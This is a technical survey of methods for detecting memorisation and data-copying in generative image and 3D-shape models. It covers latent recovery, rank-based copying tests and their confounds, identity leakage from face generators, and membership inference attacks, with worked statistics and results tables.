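A search that starts from a random code can settle in a local minimum, where every small change to the code makes the match worse even though a much better code exists elsewhere. The recovery error is therefore only an upper bound on the distance from the target image to the generator's closest image.

In the appendix, Webster and colleagues counted a search as successful if the error fell below 0.1. With MESCH, the search succeeded for 68% of training images and 67% of held-out ones. Running ten restarts per image and keeping the best result raised these figures to 98% and 99%, but the main experiments did not use restarts. Search failures can hide a real gap between training and held-out errors, though they should not create a false one if they are equally common in both sets.

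For a PGGAN trained on LSUN bedrooms, the search could not reproduce any of the generator's own outputs, even though each one has a latent code that produces it exactly. Webster and colleagues excluded generators like this from the overfitting analysis, because a large error on a photograph could mean either that the generator could not make it or that the search had failed to find its code.

Their bedroom DCGAN probably should have been treated the same way. Its median error was 0.0703 on its own outputs, 0.0706 on training images and 0.0710 on held-out ones. If these figures are right, the search did hardly better on the generator's own images than on real photographs, so the tiny gap between training and held-out errors is meaningless. The figure for its own outputs may be a misprint, because the appendix names DCGAN as a model that could recover its LSUN images.

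Latent recovery compares pixels, so, like an ordinary nearest-neighbour search, it can miss mirrored copies unless the tester also searches for mirrored targets.

### What the absence of a gap leaves open

An invertible generator has a latent code for every image, so every recovery error is zero and training and test errors cannot differ, even if the model has memorised its training images. Webster and colleagues therefore checked that their generators gave larger errors for images slightly unlike real portraits. They warped 1,800 test portraits, covered patches of them with noise, or added noise everywhere, and the errors of the three GANs rose with the amount of distortion.

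After training on 26,000 portraits, GLO had a median error of 0.0044 on both held-out and slightly distorted portraits, compared with 0.0043 on its training images. PGGAN's error on training images was almost eight times as large. GLO could therefore still reproduce its training images closely, and the gap between training and held-out errors had vanished because it could approximate other portraits equally well.

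A generator can produce a wider range of images when the search uses a larger latent space than the one used in normal sampling. StyleGAN converts its 512-number code into an intermediate vector of the same length, then feeds that vector to each of 18 layers. Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019), in *Image2StyleGAN*, found that searching over either the code or the intermediate vector did not give good matches for real photographs. When they gave each layer its own vector, for a total of 9,216 adjustable numbers, a StyleGAN trained only on human faces could reproduce cats, dogs, paintings and cars reasonably well. A test for memorisation in this larger space would probably find little difference between training and held-out faces, because the search could fit almost any image.

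Latent recovery can find images that the generator will almost never produce, because the search can use any code, whereas ordinary sampling draws codes from a fixed distribution. A random vector of 512 standard normal numbers has a length of about 22.6, give or take 0.7, and the chance of drawing one longer than 30 is less than 1 in $10^{20}$. If the search reproduces a training photograph with such a code, the photograph is stored in the network and someone with access could extract it, but it will not appear among ordinary samples. A tester interested in samples should restrict the search to typical codes.

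Even with a good search, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can miss a substantial number of copies. Suppose a tester compares 2,000 images from each set, and the generator has memorised 520 of its 26,000 training images (2%). If the recovery errors for the other training images follow the same distribution as those for the held-out images, the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions will be around 2 percentage points, plus chance variation. The test needs a difference of 5.1 points to reject at the 1% level, so it would detect the copies only about 4% of the time. The median errors would hardly differ either. Counting near-perfect recoveries would work much better, since there would be about 40 among the sampled training images and none among the held-out images.

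The 10% threshold for the gap is also close to what chance can produce. On MNIST, DCGAN's median error was 0.0300 on training digits and 0.0275 on held-out ones, a difference of 9% in the opposite direction to the one overfitting would cause. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that Gulrajani and colleagues had detected slight overfitting in a GAN using a divergence, and their own failure to detect any is compatible with that finding.

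### Inversion as a check since 2019

Later papers have often searched only for held-out images, without running the same search on training images for comparison. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) designed a GAN for very small datasets in *Towards Faster and Stabilized GAN Training for High-fidelity Few-shot Image Synthesis*. They trained on 90% of the images, searched for each of the other 10% with 1,000 updates, and measured the difference between each image and its closest match using LPIPS, a distance based on network features. The table shows results for two of their datasets; lower is better.

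| Model and training length | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 20,000 iterations | 2.113 | 2.073 |
| Baseline, 40,000 iterations | 2.513 | 2.171 |
| New GAN, 40,000 iterations | 1.821 | 1.918 |
| New GAN, 80,000 iterations | 1.897 | 1.986 |

They attributed the baseline's decline to mode collapse. *Learning Spatially-Adaptive Squeeze-Excitation Networks for Image Synthesis and Image Recognition* (2021) uses the same procedure but treats a low error as a sign of less overfitting. Without the error on training images, the procedure cannot distinguish mode collapse from overfitting. The cat and dog collections also have only 160 and 389 images, which leaves about 16 and 39 for testing.

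In *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, Friedman and Weiss (2024) applied the search to much stronger GANs, including StyleGAN-XL, and restarted it several times for each image. The search reproduced StyleGAN-XL's own outputs almost exactly, but its errors on training images were about ten times as large. For one training photograph of a bird, the best match was a realistic picture of a different bird. This is good evidence that StyleGAN-XL had not stored most of its training images.

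Their other results show that recovery error depends heavily on the kind of image. A StyleGAN-XL trained on blue herons had similar errors for herons and sports cars, because it could match the background and overall layout of both. It matched plain single-colour images better than the herons it was trained on. If the held-out images are simpler or busier than the training images, that difference alone can create or hide a gap in recovery error between the two sets.

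Friedman and Weiss also tried to account for how likely each image is under the generator. Two photographs may be equally far from the nearest output even though many latent codes produce images close to one and hardly any produce images close to the other. To capture this difference, they added a little Gaussian noise to the generator's output and estimated each photograph's density over all latent codes. GANs with excellent FID scores assigned held-out images a much lower density than other types of model did.

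Researchers also compare reconstruction errors for other generative models. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) studies models that gradually turn noise into images. It mixes a real image with noise and measures how well the model restores the image, which requires no search for a latent code. A perfect model would have the same average error on training and validation images, and the difference between the two averages grows as a model overfits. Privacy attacks use such errors to decide whether a particular image was in the training set. *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (2025) reports that when a diffusion model works in the compressed space of an autoencoder, the structure of that space affects how much the model memorises.

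### Familiar people in new photographs

A generator can reveal who was in its training set without reproducing any photograph. If it makes a new picture of a training subject with a different pose and expression, the pixels may be far from those of every real picture of that person, and latent recovery would then not detect the resemblance. Webster and colleagues noticed something similar when a GAN trained on LSUN towers produced a recognisable Eiffel Tower.

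*This Person (Probably) Exists. Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces* (2021) tests whether a GAN's generated faces reveal who was in its training set. The method uses a face classifier that recognises a list of people, some of whom were in the training set. The classifier learns from other photographs of them, so the tester does not need the training images. The tester generates twice as many faces as there are people on the list, has the classifier match each face to a person, and counts the matches for each person. People who are matched unusually often were probably in the training set. The rest of the list serves as the baseline, as a held-out set does in other tests.

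The main experiment used 8,631 people and about 17,000 generated faces, or roughly two per person. A person's name had to come up about 20 times, ten times the average, to count as a detection. Precision is the share of detected people who were in the training set, and recall is the share of people in the training set who were detected. The results are for StyleGAN.

| People in training set | Training photographs | Precision by guessing | Precision | Recall |
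|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10,000 | 0.35% | 24.6% | 56.7% |
| 58 | 20,000 | 0.67% | 40.5% | 51.7% |
| 111 | 40,000 | 1.3% | 69.5% | 36.9% |
| 220 | 80,000 | 2.6% | 75.5% | 16.8% |
| 440 | 160,000 | 5.1% | 42.9% | 2.7% |
| 880 | 320,000 | 10.2% | 14.3% | 0.3% |

With 220 people, the percentages correspond to 49 detections, 37 of them correct. With 880 people, the method did little better than guessing. The fixed threshold explains part of this decline. If a generator produced only the faces of 880 training subjects, each would appear about 20 times, and many would narrowly miss the threshold. A looser threshold of about two appearances avoids this problem, but its precision with 880 people was still only 12.5%. StyleGAN was therefore not simply repeating the same 880 faces, but weaker leakage could have gone unnoticed. The classifier was right about 86% of the time on real photographs. Webster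 and colleagues note that ruling out overfitting is much harder than detecting it.

A large training set does not protect people who appear in it too often. In another experiment, StyleGAN was trained on 2,000 people with 20 photographs each and 80 people with 300 each. The method detected 22.5% of the 80 with a precision of 56%, against 0.9% by guessing. FID stopped improving after about 17,000 iterations, but the attack's precision kept rising with further training. *Synthetic Iris Image Databases and Identity Leakage* (2025) similarly reports that iris models trained for longer replicated more identities.

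### False alarms in synthetic face collections

Face recognition developers increasingly train on generated faces, partly to protect the privacy of real people, so they need to know whether those faces are new. *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (2024) uses a face recognition network to compare every generated face in a collection with every real face in the generator's training set, and looks for pairs that are unusually similar.

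Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026) show in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* that the usual threshold for calling two faces a match is badly wrong. They set the threshold so that two different people match 0.1% of the time, then looked for the closest real face to each generated one. By this rule, every image in all nine synthetic collections they tested leaked an identity from CASIA-WebFace, a set of 494,000 photographs. But five of the nine collections had no connection with CASIA-WebFace. They call these false matches phantom leakage.

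If one comparison in a thousand gives a false match, comparing a face with 494,000 photographs should give about 494 false matches. The results also depended heavily on the recognition network. For one collection compared with CelebA portraits, the apparent leakage was 0.3% with one network and 97.4% with another.

Their alternative, Scaled Overlap, averages the similarities from five networks and adds a baseline. It finds each generated face's similarity to the closest real face, and each real face's similarity to the closest real face of a *different* person. The score is 100 times the probability that a randomly chosen generated face has a higher similarity than a randomly chosen real face. If the generated faces score 0.5 and 0.7 and the real ones 0.4 and 0.6, the generated face is higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the score is 75. A score of 50 means that generated faces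 are no closer to real people than real people are to one another.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues found leakage in two collections generated by GANs, SFace2 and IDNet, and in one generated by a diffusion model, CemiFace. The leakage in CemiFace came mainly from the real identities used to guide the generation of each face. But the score measures only average closeness, so a generator that favours average-looking faces could score above 50 without copying anyone.

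Tests based on face recognition can also miss poor-quality copies. Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz (2025), in *LCMem*, point out that networks trained to recognise people fail on degraded images, while those trained to detect copies recognise a degraded duplicate but miss a new picture of the same person. They trained one network for both tasks. It can compare a generated sample with 122,825 training images in 1.3 milliseconds, fast enough to check samples while a model is still producing them.

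## Data-copying tests based on distance to the training set

Latent recovery requires access to the generator and a search that can fail, whereas the test that Meehan and colleagues proposed in 2020 needs only training, held-out and generated images. The test measures the distance from each generated and each held-out image to its nearest training image, then compares which set's distances tend to be smaller.

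### Comparing the distances by rank

Let $T$ be the training set, $P$ the real distribution and $Q$ the generator's distribution. The distance from a point $x$ to the training set is

$$d(x) = \min_{t\in T}\|x-t\|^2$$

Now draw a real point $X$ from $P$ and a generated point $Y$ from $Q$. Meehan and colleagues base their definition on the probability that the generated point is the further of the two:

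$$\Delta_T(P,Q) = \Pr[d(Y) > d(X)]$$

If the model has learned the real distribution perfectly, this probability is ½. If the model returns only exact training images, every $d(Y)$ is zero and so is the probability. A value below ½ means that generated points tend to be closer to the training set than new real points are. Only the order of the distances matters, so squaring them makes no difference and a few extreme values have little influence.

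The Mann–Whitney test estimates this probability from samples. With $n$ held-out and $m$ generated points there are $mn$ possible pairs, and the statistic $U$ counts the pairs in which the generated point is further from the training set. The ratio $U/mn$ estimates $\Delta_T$. Instead of checking every pair, the tester can sort all the distances together, add up the ranks of the generated ones to get $R$, and compute

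$$U = R - \frac{m(m+1)}{2}$$

Suppose the held-out distances are 3, 5, 6 and 8 and the generated distances are 1, 2, 4 and 7. When all eight are sorted together, the generated distances have ranks 1, 2, 4 and 7, which add up to 14, so $U = 14 - 10 = 4$. Counting directly also gives 4, since the generated distance 4 exceeds one held-out distance, 7 exceeds three, and 1 and 2 exceed none. The estimate of $\Delta_T$ is 4/16, or 0.25.

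Under the null hypothesis that $\Delta_T=\tfrac12$ because the model matches the real distribution, $U$ has a mean of $mn/2$, and its z-score is

$$Z_U = \frac{U - mn/2}{\sqrt{mn(m+n+1)/12}}$$

In the example this is (4 − 8)/3.46, or about −1.15. The normal approximation gives a p-value of 12%, but the exact value is 17%, because 12 of the 70 possible orderings have a $U$ of 4 or less. Meehan and colleagues use the approximation only when each sample has more than 20 points.

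A z-score measures the strength of the evidence, which grows with the sample size even if the degree of copying stays the same. With $N$ points in each set, the score is roughly $(\Delta_T-\tfrac12)\sqrt{6N}$. If $\Delta_T$ is 0.45, the expected score is −1.2 with 100 points in each set and −12 with 10,000. Unlike $U/mn$, z-scores are therefore comparable only between tests of the same size. Meehan and colleagues proved that $U/mn$ converges to $\Delta_T$. With 1,000 points in each set, the probability that it falls below $\Delta_T$ by 0.1 or more is under 0.005%.

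The test is not very sensitive to rare copies. If 2% of a model's outputs are exact copies and the rest are like new real data, $\Delta_T$ falls only from 0.50 to 0.49. The expected z-score is then −1.1 with 2,000 points in each set and −2.4 with 10,000.

### Dividing the space into cells

A model can copy in one region and underfit in another, and the short and long distances may then cancel out. Meehan and colleagues therefore define data-copying region by region. A model copies if there is any region $\mathcal{C}$ of the data space in which

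$$\Delta_T(P|_{\mathcal{C}},\,Q|_{\mathcal{C}}) < \tfrac12$$

where $P|_{\mathcal{C}}$ and $Q|_{\mathcal{C}}$ are the two distributions restricted to that region. Their variational autoencoder trained on MNIST had a z-score of −8.54 in one region and +3.30 in another.

Nobody can check every possible region, so the tester divides the space into cells by running k-means, a standard clustering method, on the training set. Each cell $\pi$ gets its own z-score $Z_\pi$. The summary score $C_T$ is their average, weighted by the share $P_n(\pi)$ of held-out points in each cell:

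$$C_T = \frac{\sum_\pi P_n(\pi)\,Z_\pi}{\sum_\pi P_n(\pi)}$$

The sums leave out cells with too few generated points. A separate test compares the share of held-out points in each cell with the share of generated points, because a model can produce far too many images of one kind without copying any training images.

$C_T$ is harder to interpret than a single z-score. If two equally weighted cells score −6 and +6, the average is zero, which doesn't show that the cells differ. Looking at the lowest cell avoids this but requires a stricter threshold, because with 20 cells, a perfect model has a 64% chance that at least one falls below the usual 5% cutoff of −1.64. Averaging also reduces chance variation, so for a perfect model and 20 equally weighted cells, $C_T$ has a standard deviation of about 0.22 instead of 1. A score of −1 would therefore be strong evidence against the null hypothesis.

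### Tests on models with known copying

Kernel density estimators are convenient for checking such a test, because their bandwidth $\sigma$ controls how much they copy. Meehan and colleagues proved that, at the bandwidth with the highest expected likelihood on new data, a weighted average of squared distances to the training points is the same for real and generated samples. The score should therefore be near zero close to that bandwidth, negative below it and positive above it.

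Their first experiment used "moons", a dataset of points along two interlocking curves in the plane. They fitted the estimator to 2,000 training points and compared 1,000 generated points with 1,000 held-out ones, at bandwidths from 0.001 to 10. The likelihood was highest at a bandwidth of about 0.13. $C_T$ crossed zero there and fell sharply at smaller bandwidths.

Most of the other tests missed the copying:

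- The Fréchet distance, which is FID without the Inception features, was effectively constant at all bandwidths up to the best one.
- The same was true of a binning test, which counts the cells where the shares of training and generated points differ significantly.
- Precision and recall curves measure how realistic the samples are and how much of the real data they cover. They were nearly identical at all these bandwidths.
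- The three-sample MMD test that Esteban, Hyland and Rätsch had used on medical records gave p-values well above 0.5 throughout, even when the estimator was almost exactly replaying its training set.

Leave-one-out nearest-neighbour accuracy responded only mildly to data-copying. $C_T$ has an advantage because the tester searches the whole training set for each generated point's nearest neighbour, so the search includes any training point that the generator copied.

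The second experiment used MNIST, with 50,000 training digits, 10,000 held-out digits and 10,000 generated digits. An autoencoder compressed each digit to a code of 64 numbers, and all distances were measured between these codes. $C_T$ again responded strongly to small and large bandwidths, but it was already negative at the bandwidth with the highest likelihood. Meehan and colleagues describe $C_T$ as moving from about −13 to +13 as the model goes from overfitting to underfitting. Under the normal approximation, a score of −13 would be overwhelming evidence of copying, but in this experiment even the best available model may score well below zero.

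They then trained twenty variational autoencoders on MNIST, with latent codes of 5 to 100 numbers and hidden layers that grew in proportion. $C_T$ was positive for the smallest models, negative for the largest, and near zero for those with the best held-out likelihood bound, which is the closest thing to a likelihood that these models provide. The gap between the training and held-out bounds did not reveal the overfitting, and the three-sample MMD test gave p-values of almost 1 for every model.

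### BigGAN

To test a GAN, Meehan and colleagues used a BigGAN already trained on ImageNet. They could not change its size, so they varied its truncation threshold. BigGAN's latent code consists of standard normal numbers, and truncation redraws any number beyond the threshold. A lower threshold gives better-looking but less varied images.

They tested BigGAN on three of the thousand ImageNet classes separately: coffee, soap bubbles and schooners. Each class had 1,300 training images, 2,000 generated images and only 50 held-out images. They reduced each image's 2,048 Inception features to 64. $C_T$ was well below zero until the threshold was close to its maximum, and they concluded that BigGAN places too much probability near its training images.

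The small number of held-out images limits this result. It allowed only three cells per class, and 50 images are too few to put 20 in each cell. At a truncation threshold of 2, the cells shown as examples of copying scored −1.46 for coffee and −1.00 for soap bubbles, neither significant on its own at the 5% level. If a cell held a third of the held-out images and a third of the generated ones, a score of −1.46 would mean that the generated image was closer to the training set than the held-out image in about 60% of pairs.

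The features may also have biased the test towards finding copying. The Inception network was trained on ImageNet's training photographs, and the reduction to 64 numbers was fitted to them too. If the network represents these photographs slightly differently from new ones, held-out images will lie further from the training set, and generated images will look close by comparison.

### Closer without copying

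A model can also get a negative score without having seen the training set, because points in dense regions of the data usually have close neighbours. For example, if the training set is 1,000 points from a standard normal distribution, a new point at 0 is on average about 0.001 from its nearest training point, and a new point at 2 is about 0.009 from its nearest. A generator that produces too many points near 0 will therefore appear to copy the training set, even if it was trained on entirely different data.

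Majhi and Bagchi demonstrated this with standard normal data in ten dimensions, using 200 training and 200 held-out points. Two of their models had no access to the training set and drew from a normal distribution with the wrong standard deviation. A third model copied 20% of its samples from the training set.

| Model | $Z_U$ | p-value from relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 0.7, no access to the training set | −9.8 | 0.91 |
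| Standard deviation 1.3, no access to the training set | +10.3 | 0.79 |
| One sample in five copied | −3.7 | 0.0005 |

The model that copied nothing had a much more negative score than the one that copied a fifth of its output. More data would not help, because Majhi and Bagchi proved that if a model's samples are closer to the training set than real data are, for whatever reason, the test's probability of rejecting the null hypothesis approaches 1 as the number of samples grows.

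The p-values in the last column come from shuffling the labels "training" and "held-out" among the real points, as in their nearest-neighbour test, and recomputing $Z_U$ each time. A model that favours dense regions is close to all real points there, so its score stays about equally negative after relabelling. A model that copies is close only to the actual training points, so its original score is more negative than the shuffled scores.

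Truncation has the same effect as a standard deviation that is too small. A generator that outputs its latent code unchanged would model standard normal data perfectly. A truncation threshold of 2 would reduce the standard deviation of its samples from 1 to 0.88, and a threshold of 1 to 0.54. It would then score below zero although it had memorised nothing. BigGAN's scores rose towards zero as the threshold rose, as this explanation predicts. The scores show that BigGAN's truncated samples lay closer to training images than real photographs did, but not that it had memorised those images.

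Meehan and colleagues are still right in one sense, because their definition of data-copying covers any model whose samples are too close to the training set in some region, whatever the cause. Smaller cells would also weaken the objection, because density varies less within them, but with only three per class the cells are probably too large.

### Separating memorisation from lost variety

In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) computed $C_T$ for 13 models trained on CIFAR-10, then recomputed it with unseen test images in place of the training set. The scores hardly changed, so they must mostly have measured something other than memorisation.

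Stein and colleagues drew 1,000 training and 1,000 held-out points from a two-dimensional mixture of five Gaussians and scored several artificial models. They also tried a modified score that swaps the roles of the training and generated sets. It measures how far each training point and each held-out point lies from the nearest *generated* point, and tests whether the training points are closer.

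| Model | $C_T$ | Modified $C_T$ |
|---|---|---|
| True distribution | −0.23 | 0.05 |
| Only the five cluster centres | −16.14 | −0.86 |
| Replayed training points | −25.26 | −16.71 |
| Clusters 1.5 times too wide | 7.16 | −0.62 |
| Clusters 4.5 times too wide | 18.42 | 1.37 |

The original score is almost the same for a model that produces only cluster centres as for one that replays its training set, while the modified score clearly separates the two. Like latent recovery, the modified score is computed by checking real images for matches among the model's outputs, but it uses a finite sample instead of a search, which limits its power on large training sets. If a tester compares 50,000 training images with 2,000 generated ones, at most 4% of the training images can have a copy in the sample. On CIFAR-10, the modified score did not correlate well with the share of copied images either.

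The original score does respond to memorisation when nothing else changes. In another experiment, Stein and colleagues used a deep variational autoencoder to make several sets of 30,000 portraits, with each set containing more faithful reconstructions of training portraits than the last. $C_T$ was positive for loose reconstructions and became steadily more negative as they grew closer to the originals.

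Results on ImageNet show how strongly a loss of variety can affect the score. DiT, a diffusion model, has a guidance setting that makes its images more typical of the requested class and less varied. Stronger guidance lowered its $C_T$ from +34 to −43, although a search found no conclusive evidence of pixel-level copies in any ImageNet model. Stein and colleagues measured distances with DINOv2, a network trained without labels on a large image collection, and tested all thousand classes together. These choices were enough to change BigGAN's result from apparent copying to apparent underfitting, with a score of +122.

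Majhi and Bagchi compared the normal approximation with relabelling on small image generators. Of 24 models that reproduced essentially nothing, the global z-score flagged 10 as copiers with the normal approximation and 5 with relabelling. The average score after relabelling, which the normal approximation assumes to be zero, ranged from −10.8 for a diffusion model to +14.8 for a GAN. Both versions detected all four models that copied heavily. As with their nearest-neighbour test, the five rejections that remained under relabelling reflect a milder dependence on the training images, and reliable detection required about 50 copies among 500 samples.

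### Copying one training point at a time

Even with cells, copying can go unnoticed if the copied points are scattered among poor samples. Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Data-Copying in Generative Models*, replaced the regions with small balls around individual training points. Let $p(B)$ and $q(B)$ be the probabilities that a real and a generated sample fall in a ball $B$. A generated sample is a copy of the training point $x$ if it lies in some ball centred at $x$ with

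$$q(B) \ge \lambda\,p(B) \quad\text{and}\quad p(B)\le\gamma$$

The user chooses $\lambda$, the minimum factor by which the ball must be overrepresented in the generated data, and $\gamma$, the maximum share of real data it may contain. With $\lambda=20$ and $\gamma=0.00025$, a ball that contains 0.01% of real data and 0.5% of generated data qualifies, because it is overrepresented by a factor of 50 and contains less than 0.025% of real data. The data-copy rate is the share of all generated samples that are copies by this definition. It is zero for a perfect model and 100% for one that only reproduces its training set, provided the real data have a finite density.

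To estimate the rate, the tester follows three steps:

1. Draw a large sample from the generator.
2. For each training point, find the largest ball that meets both conditions.
3. Draw a fresh generated sample and count the share that falls inside any of these balls.

$p(B)$ is hard to estimate for balls so small that they contain no training point except their centre. Bhattacharjee and colleagues estimate the probability of a larger ball and scale it down. If the data have $k$ intrinsic dimensions, halving the radius of a small ball divides its probability by about $2^k$, which is 4 for $k = 2$ and about a million for $k = 20$. The method needs no held-out set, but if $k$ is off by one, the estimate changes by a factor of two each time the radius halves.

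They proved that the estimated rate is accurate, up to a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ in the rate and in both settings, if the number of training points is at least of order

$$\frac{d\,\log\!\big(d/(\delta\varepsilon p_\varepsilon)\big)}{\varepsilon^2\,p_\varepsilon}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the data, $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure, and $p_\varepsilon$ is the probability mass below which balls follow the scaling rule closely. Smooth distributions have a larger $p_\varepsilon$. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also proved that for some distributions no method can succeed with fewer than about $1/p_\varepsilon$ training points, so detection is impossible without a smoothness assumption. In practice $p_\varepsilon$ is unknown, and they regard the guarantee as a proof of convergence more than a guide to sample size. The theory also requires a number of generated samples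 that grows with $dn^2$, where $n$ is the number of training points. For CIFAR-10, $dn^2$ is nearly eight trillion.

Their experiment used "halfmoons", another version of the two interlocking curves, with 2,000 training points. The model copied 20 of these points with slight noise and drew the rest of its output from a blurred version of the real distribution. The table gives the median p-value over ten runs. For the older test, the p-value is for the lowest z-score of any cell.

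| Test | Perfect model | 10% copied | 20% copied | 30% copied | 40% copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise test | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Older test, 1 cell | 0.541 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.858 | 0.026 |
| Older test, 5 cells | 0.113 | 0.976 | 0.780 | 0.081 | 0.007 |
| Older test, 10 cells | 0.090 | 0.814 | 0.294 | 0.013 | 0.000 |
| Older test, 20 cells | 0.035 | 0.279 | 0.093 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

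The pointwise test detected copying at every level, whereas the older test detected it only when the model copied 30% or 40% of its output. Using more cells helped, but with 20 cells the median p-value for a perfect model was only 0.035. The p-values are not corrected for choosing the lowest of 20 scores.

The example suits the new method well because the data are two-dimensional and smooth, and the model concentrates all its copying on 20 points. A ball with a probability of at most 0.00025 contains on average at most half a training point out of 2,000, so the method relies entirely on scaling down from larger balls. Bhattacharjee and colleagues started from balls containing 400 training points, a fifth of the data. This worked on the two curves, but photographs may not follow a simple scaling rule over such a range.

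The dense-region objection still partly applies to the pointwise definition. If the data are again normal in ten dimensions and the model's standard deviation is half the true one, the model's density at the centre is $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times the real density. Small balls around training points near the centre would meet the condition $\lambda=20$ even if the model had been fitted without those points. A milder error, such as a standard deviation 0.7 times the true one, would affect almost no training points.

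Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a generator could copy its training images and apply a colour filter to all of them. The results would be far from the originals in pixel space, so the method would not detect the copying.

### Three-dimensional shapes

Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) later applied the rank test to 3D shapes. In *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, they used the global z-score on models that generate objects such as chairs and lamps. To choose a distance, they first compared seven on 133 generated shapes by how often each retrieved a training shape that looked nearly identical. The most accurate was Light Field Distance, which compares the silhouettes of two objects from ten viewpoints.

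They then compared 100 generated chairs from each of several models with 100 held-out chairs.

| Model | $Z_U$ |
|---|---|
| LAS-Diffusion, without class labels | −7.02 |
| LAS-Diffusion, with class labels | −4.93 |
| Wavelet Generation | −1.35 |
| 3DShape2VecSet | 4.56 |
| Michelangelo | 9.25 |

A score of −7.02 means that the generated chair was closer to the training set in about 79% of pairs. Visual inspection supported the ranking, since LAS-Diffusion and Wavelet Generation produced near-replicas of training chairs, while the last two models produced new ones. Copying therefore explains these results better than a preference for typical chairs does.

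A high score can also come from badly formed shapes that resemble nothing in the training set. In their controlled experiments, Pu and colleagues therefore compared z-scores only between models of similar quality, measured by a Fréchet distance to held-out shapes. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 objects and used 2,500 generated and 2,500 held-out shapes for each test. Larger models had more negative scores, and larger training sets brought the scores closer to zero. Randomly rotating the training shapes changed the score from −3.12 to −1.66 at similar quality, though the model trained with rotation took 350,000 steps instead of 200,000. With samples this large, these scores mean that generated shapes were closer to the training set than held-out shapes in about 52.5% and 51.4% of pairs, so both effects are small.

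The choice of distance can reverse the conclusion. For one model, the score was −5.60 with Light Field Distance, +2.49 with a network trained to detect copied images, and +15.70 with DINOv2. *Embedding Space Selection for Detecting Memorization and Fingerprinting in Generative Models* (2024) compares $C_T$ scores from two common types of image encoder, convolutional networks and vision transformers. It interprets higher scores as greater originality, which is valid only if the samples are also good.

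Prompting a model with the captions of training objects also biases the z-score downwards, and Pu and colleagues generated most of their shapes this way. A model given the caption of a particular training lamp should produce something similar to that lamp even if it generalises well, whereas the held-out shapes have their own captions. Michelangelo scored 9.25 on chairs, where every prompt was "A 3D model of a chair", but −0.33 on its full training set, where the prompts were training captions. The two tests also covered different objects, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference. Pu and colleagues suggest using captions from the held-out set instead.

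## Membership inference as a test of memorisation

The rank test compares distances over a whole set of samples, so a model can pass it and still expose a few of its training records. Membership inference tests whether a particular record, such as a photograph or a patient's file, was in the training set. Hayes, Melis and colleagues (2017) presented the first such attacks on generative models in *LOGAN* and pointed out that membership can itself be private. If a medical GAN was trained only on patients with one disease, anyone who can tell that a person's record was in the training set learns that person's diagnosis.

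### Scores, thresholds and error rates

An attack gives each candidate record $x$ a score $s(x)$, which should be higher for training records, and labels $x$ a member if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. To measure how well this works, the tester applies it to records known to come from the training set and to held-out ones. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of training records above the threshold, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of held-out records above it:

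$$\text{TPR}(\tau)=\Pr[s(x)>\tau \mid x \text{ in training set}], \qquad \text{FPR}(\tau)=\Pr[s(x)>\tau \mid x \text{ held out}]$$

Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR). The area under the curve of TPR against FPR (AUC) summarises the attack's performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a random training record has a higher score than a random held-out one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

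Average measures such as AUC and accuracy can hide serious leaks. Suppose a model completely reveals 10 of its 1,000 training records and nothing about the other 990. An attack that recognises those ten and guesses on the rest has an AUC of 0.505, and with equal numbers of training and held-out records its accuracy is at most 50.5%. Both scores are close to chance, so the model looks safe. The true positive rate at a very low false positive rate is more informative, because the attack identifies 1% of the training records with no false alarms.

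The attack's precision also depends on the share of members among the candidates. With a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 1%, about 91% of the records labelled as members are correctly labelled if half of the candidates are members. If only one candidate in a hundred is a member, the figure drops to about 9%.

### Using the discriminator's output

A GAN's discriminator learns to give training images high values. Hayes and colleagues scored every candidate image with the discriminator and labelled the $n$ highest-scoring ones as members of the training set, where $n$ is the size of that set. They trained DCGAN on a random tenth of each of two collections, which gave 1,323 photographs of faces and 6,000 CIFAR-10 images. They defined accuracy as the share of the top $n$ that are members, so guessing would score 10%. After enough training, the attack was 100% accurate on both collections. Against BEGAN,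 a GAN whose discriminator is an autoencoder, it was 62% accurate on faces and 19% on CIFAR-10.

An attacker with access only to generated images can train a new GAN on them and use its discriminator instead of the original GAN's. Against DCGAN, this lowered the attack's accuracy to 40% on faces and 37% on CIFAR-10.

The perfect scores show what the discriminator has stored, which may differ greatly from what the generator can produce. Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models*, attacked a CIFAR-10 GAN whose images were too blurry to show recognisable objects. Its discriminator still separated training from held-out images with 97.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

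Shateri, Messina and colleagues (2023), in *Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack*, tracked the discriminator's output as a GAN trained on MNIST. After several hundred epochs, the discriminator gave high values to training digits and low values to test digits and generated ones. By this measure, the generated digits resembled new data more than training data. A discriminator can therefore leak membership even when the generator generalises well, as *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music* (2025) also notes. Developers usually discard the discriminator after training, so the leak matters mainly when they publish the whole GAN.

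### Counting nearby samples

Hayes and colleagues also tried ranking real images by their average distance to generated ones, but this worked no better than guessing. Most generated images have nothing to do with a given record, and they dominate the average. Hilprecht and colleagues therefore count only the close ones:

$$\hat f(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{1}\left[d(g_i,x)\le\varepsilon\right]$$

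where $g_1,\dots,g_n$ are generated images, a million in most experiments. They set $\varepsilon$ to the median distance from a candidate to its nearest generated image, so half of the candidates have at least one generated image within range.

Each model trained on a tenth of a dataset, which was 6,000 images each for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. Each attack used 100 training images and 100 held-out images. The experiments also included an easier task, set inference, in which the attacker sees the two groups of 100 and has to decide which came from the training set.

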